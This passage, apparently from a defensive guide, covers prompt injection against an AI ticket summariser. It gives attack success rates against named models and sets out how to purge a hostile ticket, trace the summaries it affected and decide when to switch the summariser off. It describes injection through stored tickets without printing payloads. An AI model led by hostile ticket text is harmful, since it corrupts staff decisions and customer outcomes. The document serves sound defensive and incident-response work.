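A model's settings can affect how often attacks succeed, as can its version. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks from their competition, 35% succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. The difference between Gemini versions was larger, with 45% succeeding against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

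A pipeline can also become easier to attack even if nothing in it changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attack attempts in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of the same model, but in only 34% when it was Gemini 4 Argon. Retesting every three months with the newest available attacking model would show whether old results still hold.

### Removing a hostile ticket

When someone finds a hostile ticket, the company should first remove it from the search index, including any stored embedding or extracted record, so that it can't enter more prompts. The company should keep the original in a restricted place as evidence. Staff still have to deal with the ticket, because it may also describe a real fault or come from a customer whose account an intruder has taken over.

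Next, the company can use the logs to find and replace the summaries that drew on the ticket. Staff may already have acted on the old summaries, so someone also has to check those cases for refunds, closed tickets or bad advice to customers, starting with the actions that would be hardest to reverse.

The attacker may have sent other tickets, so the company should search the archive for the same account, web addresses and hiding method. It should then repeat the searches that used to return the hostile ticket and confirm that neither the ticket nor a summary based on it comes back. Finally, it should remove any real customer data from the ticket and add it to the test set.

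### When to switch the summariser off

The company should decide in advance what would make it stop, and give the support manager on duty the authority to do it. Reasonable triggers include:

- a confirmed leak or forbidden action, until someone has found and closed the route
- two or more manipulated summaries with the same unknown cause
- a published attack that works on the company's test copy
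- a failure of the logs, because nobody could then trace the effects of an attack

Switching off the summariser should also hide existing summaries that may be affected and stop any business rule that reads the summary field. Fixed rules would set priorities while it is off. In a day without the summariser, staff would read about 2,000 tickets in full, which is expensive but causes no lasting harm.

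Often the company can switch off only part of the summariser. If the attack came through an old ticket, removing old tickets from the prompt may be enough. If it changed only priorities, staff can keep the summaries and use fixed rules to set priorities instead. If nobody knows how the attack worked, a partial shutdown may not stop it, so the company should switch off the whole summariser.

The company should practise turning off the summaries on an ordinary working day. This would show whether staff can still handle the queue without them, and whether any forgotten program depends on the summary field.
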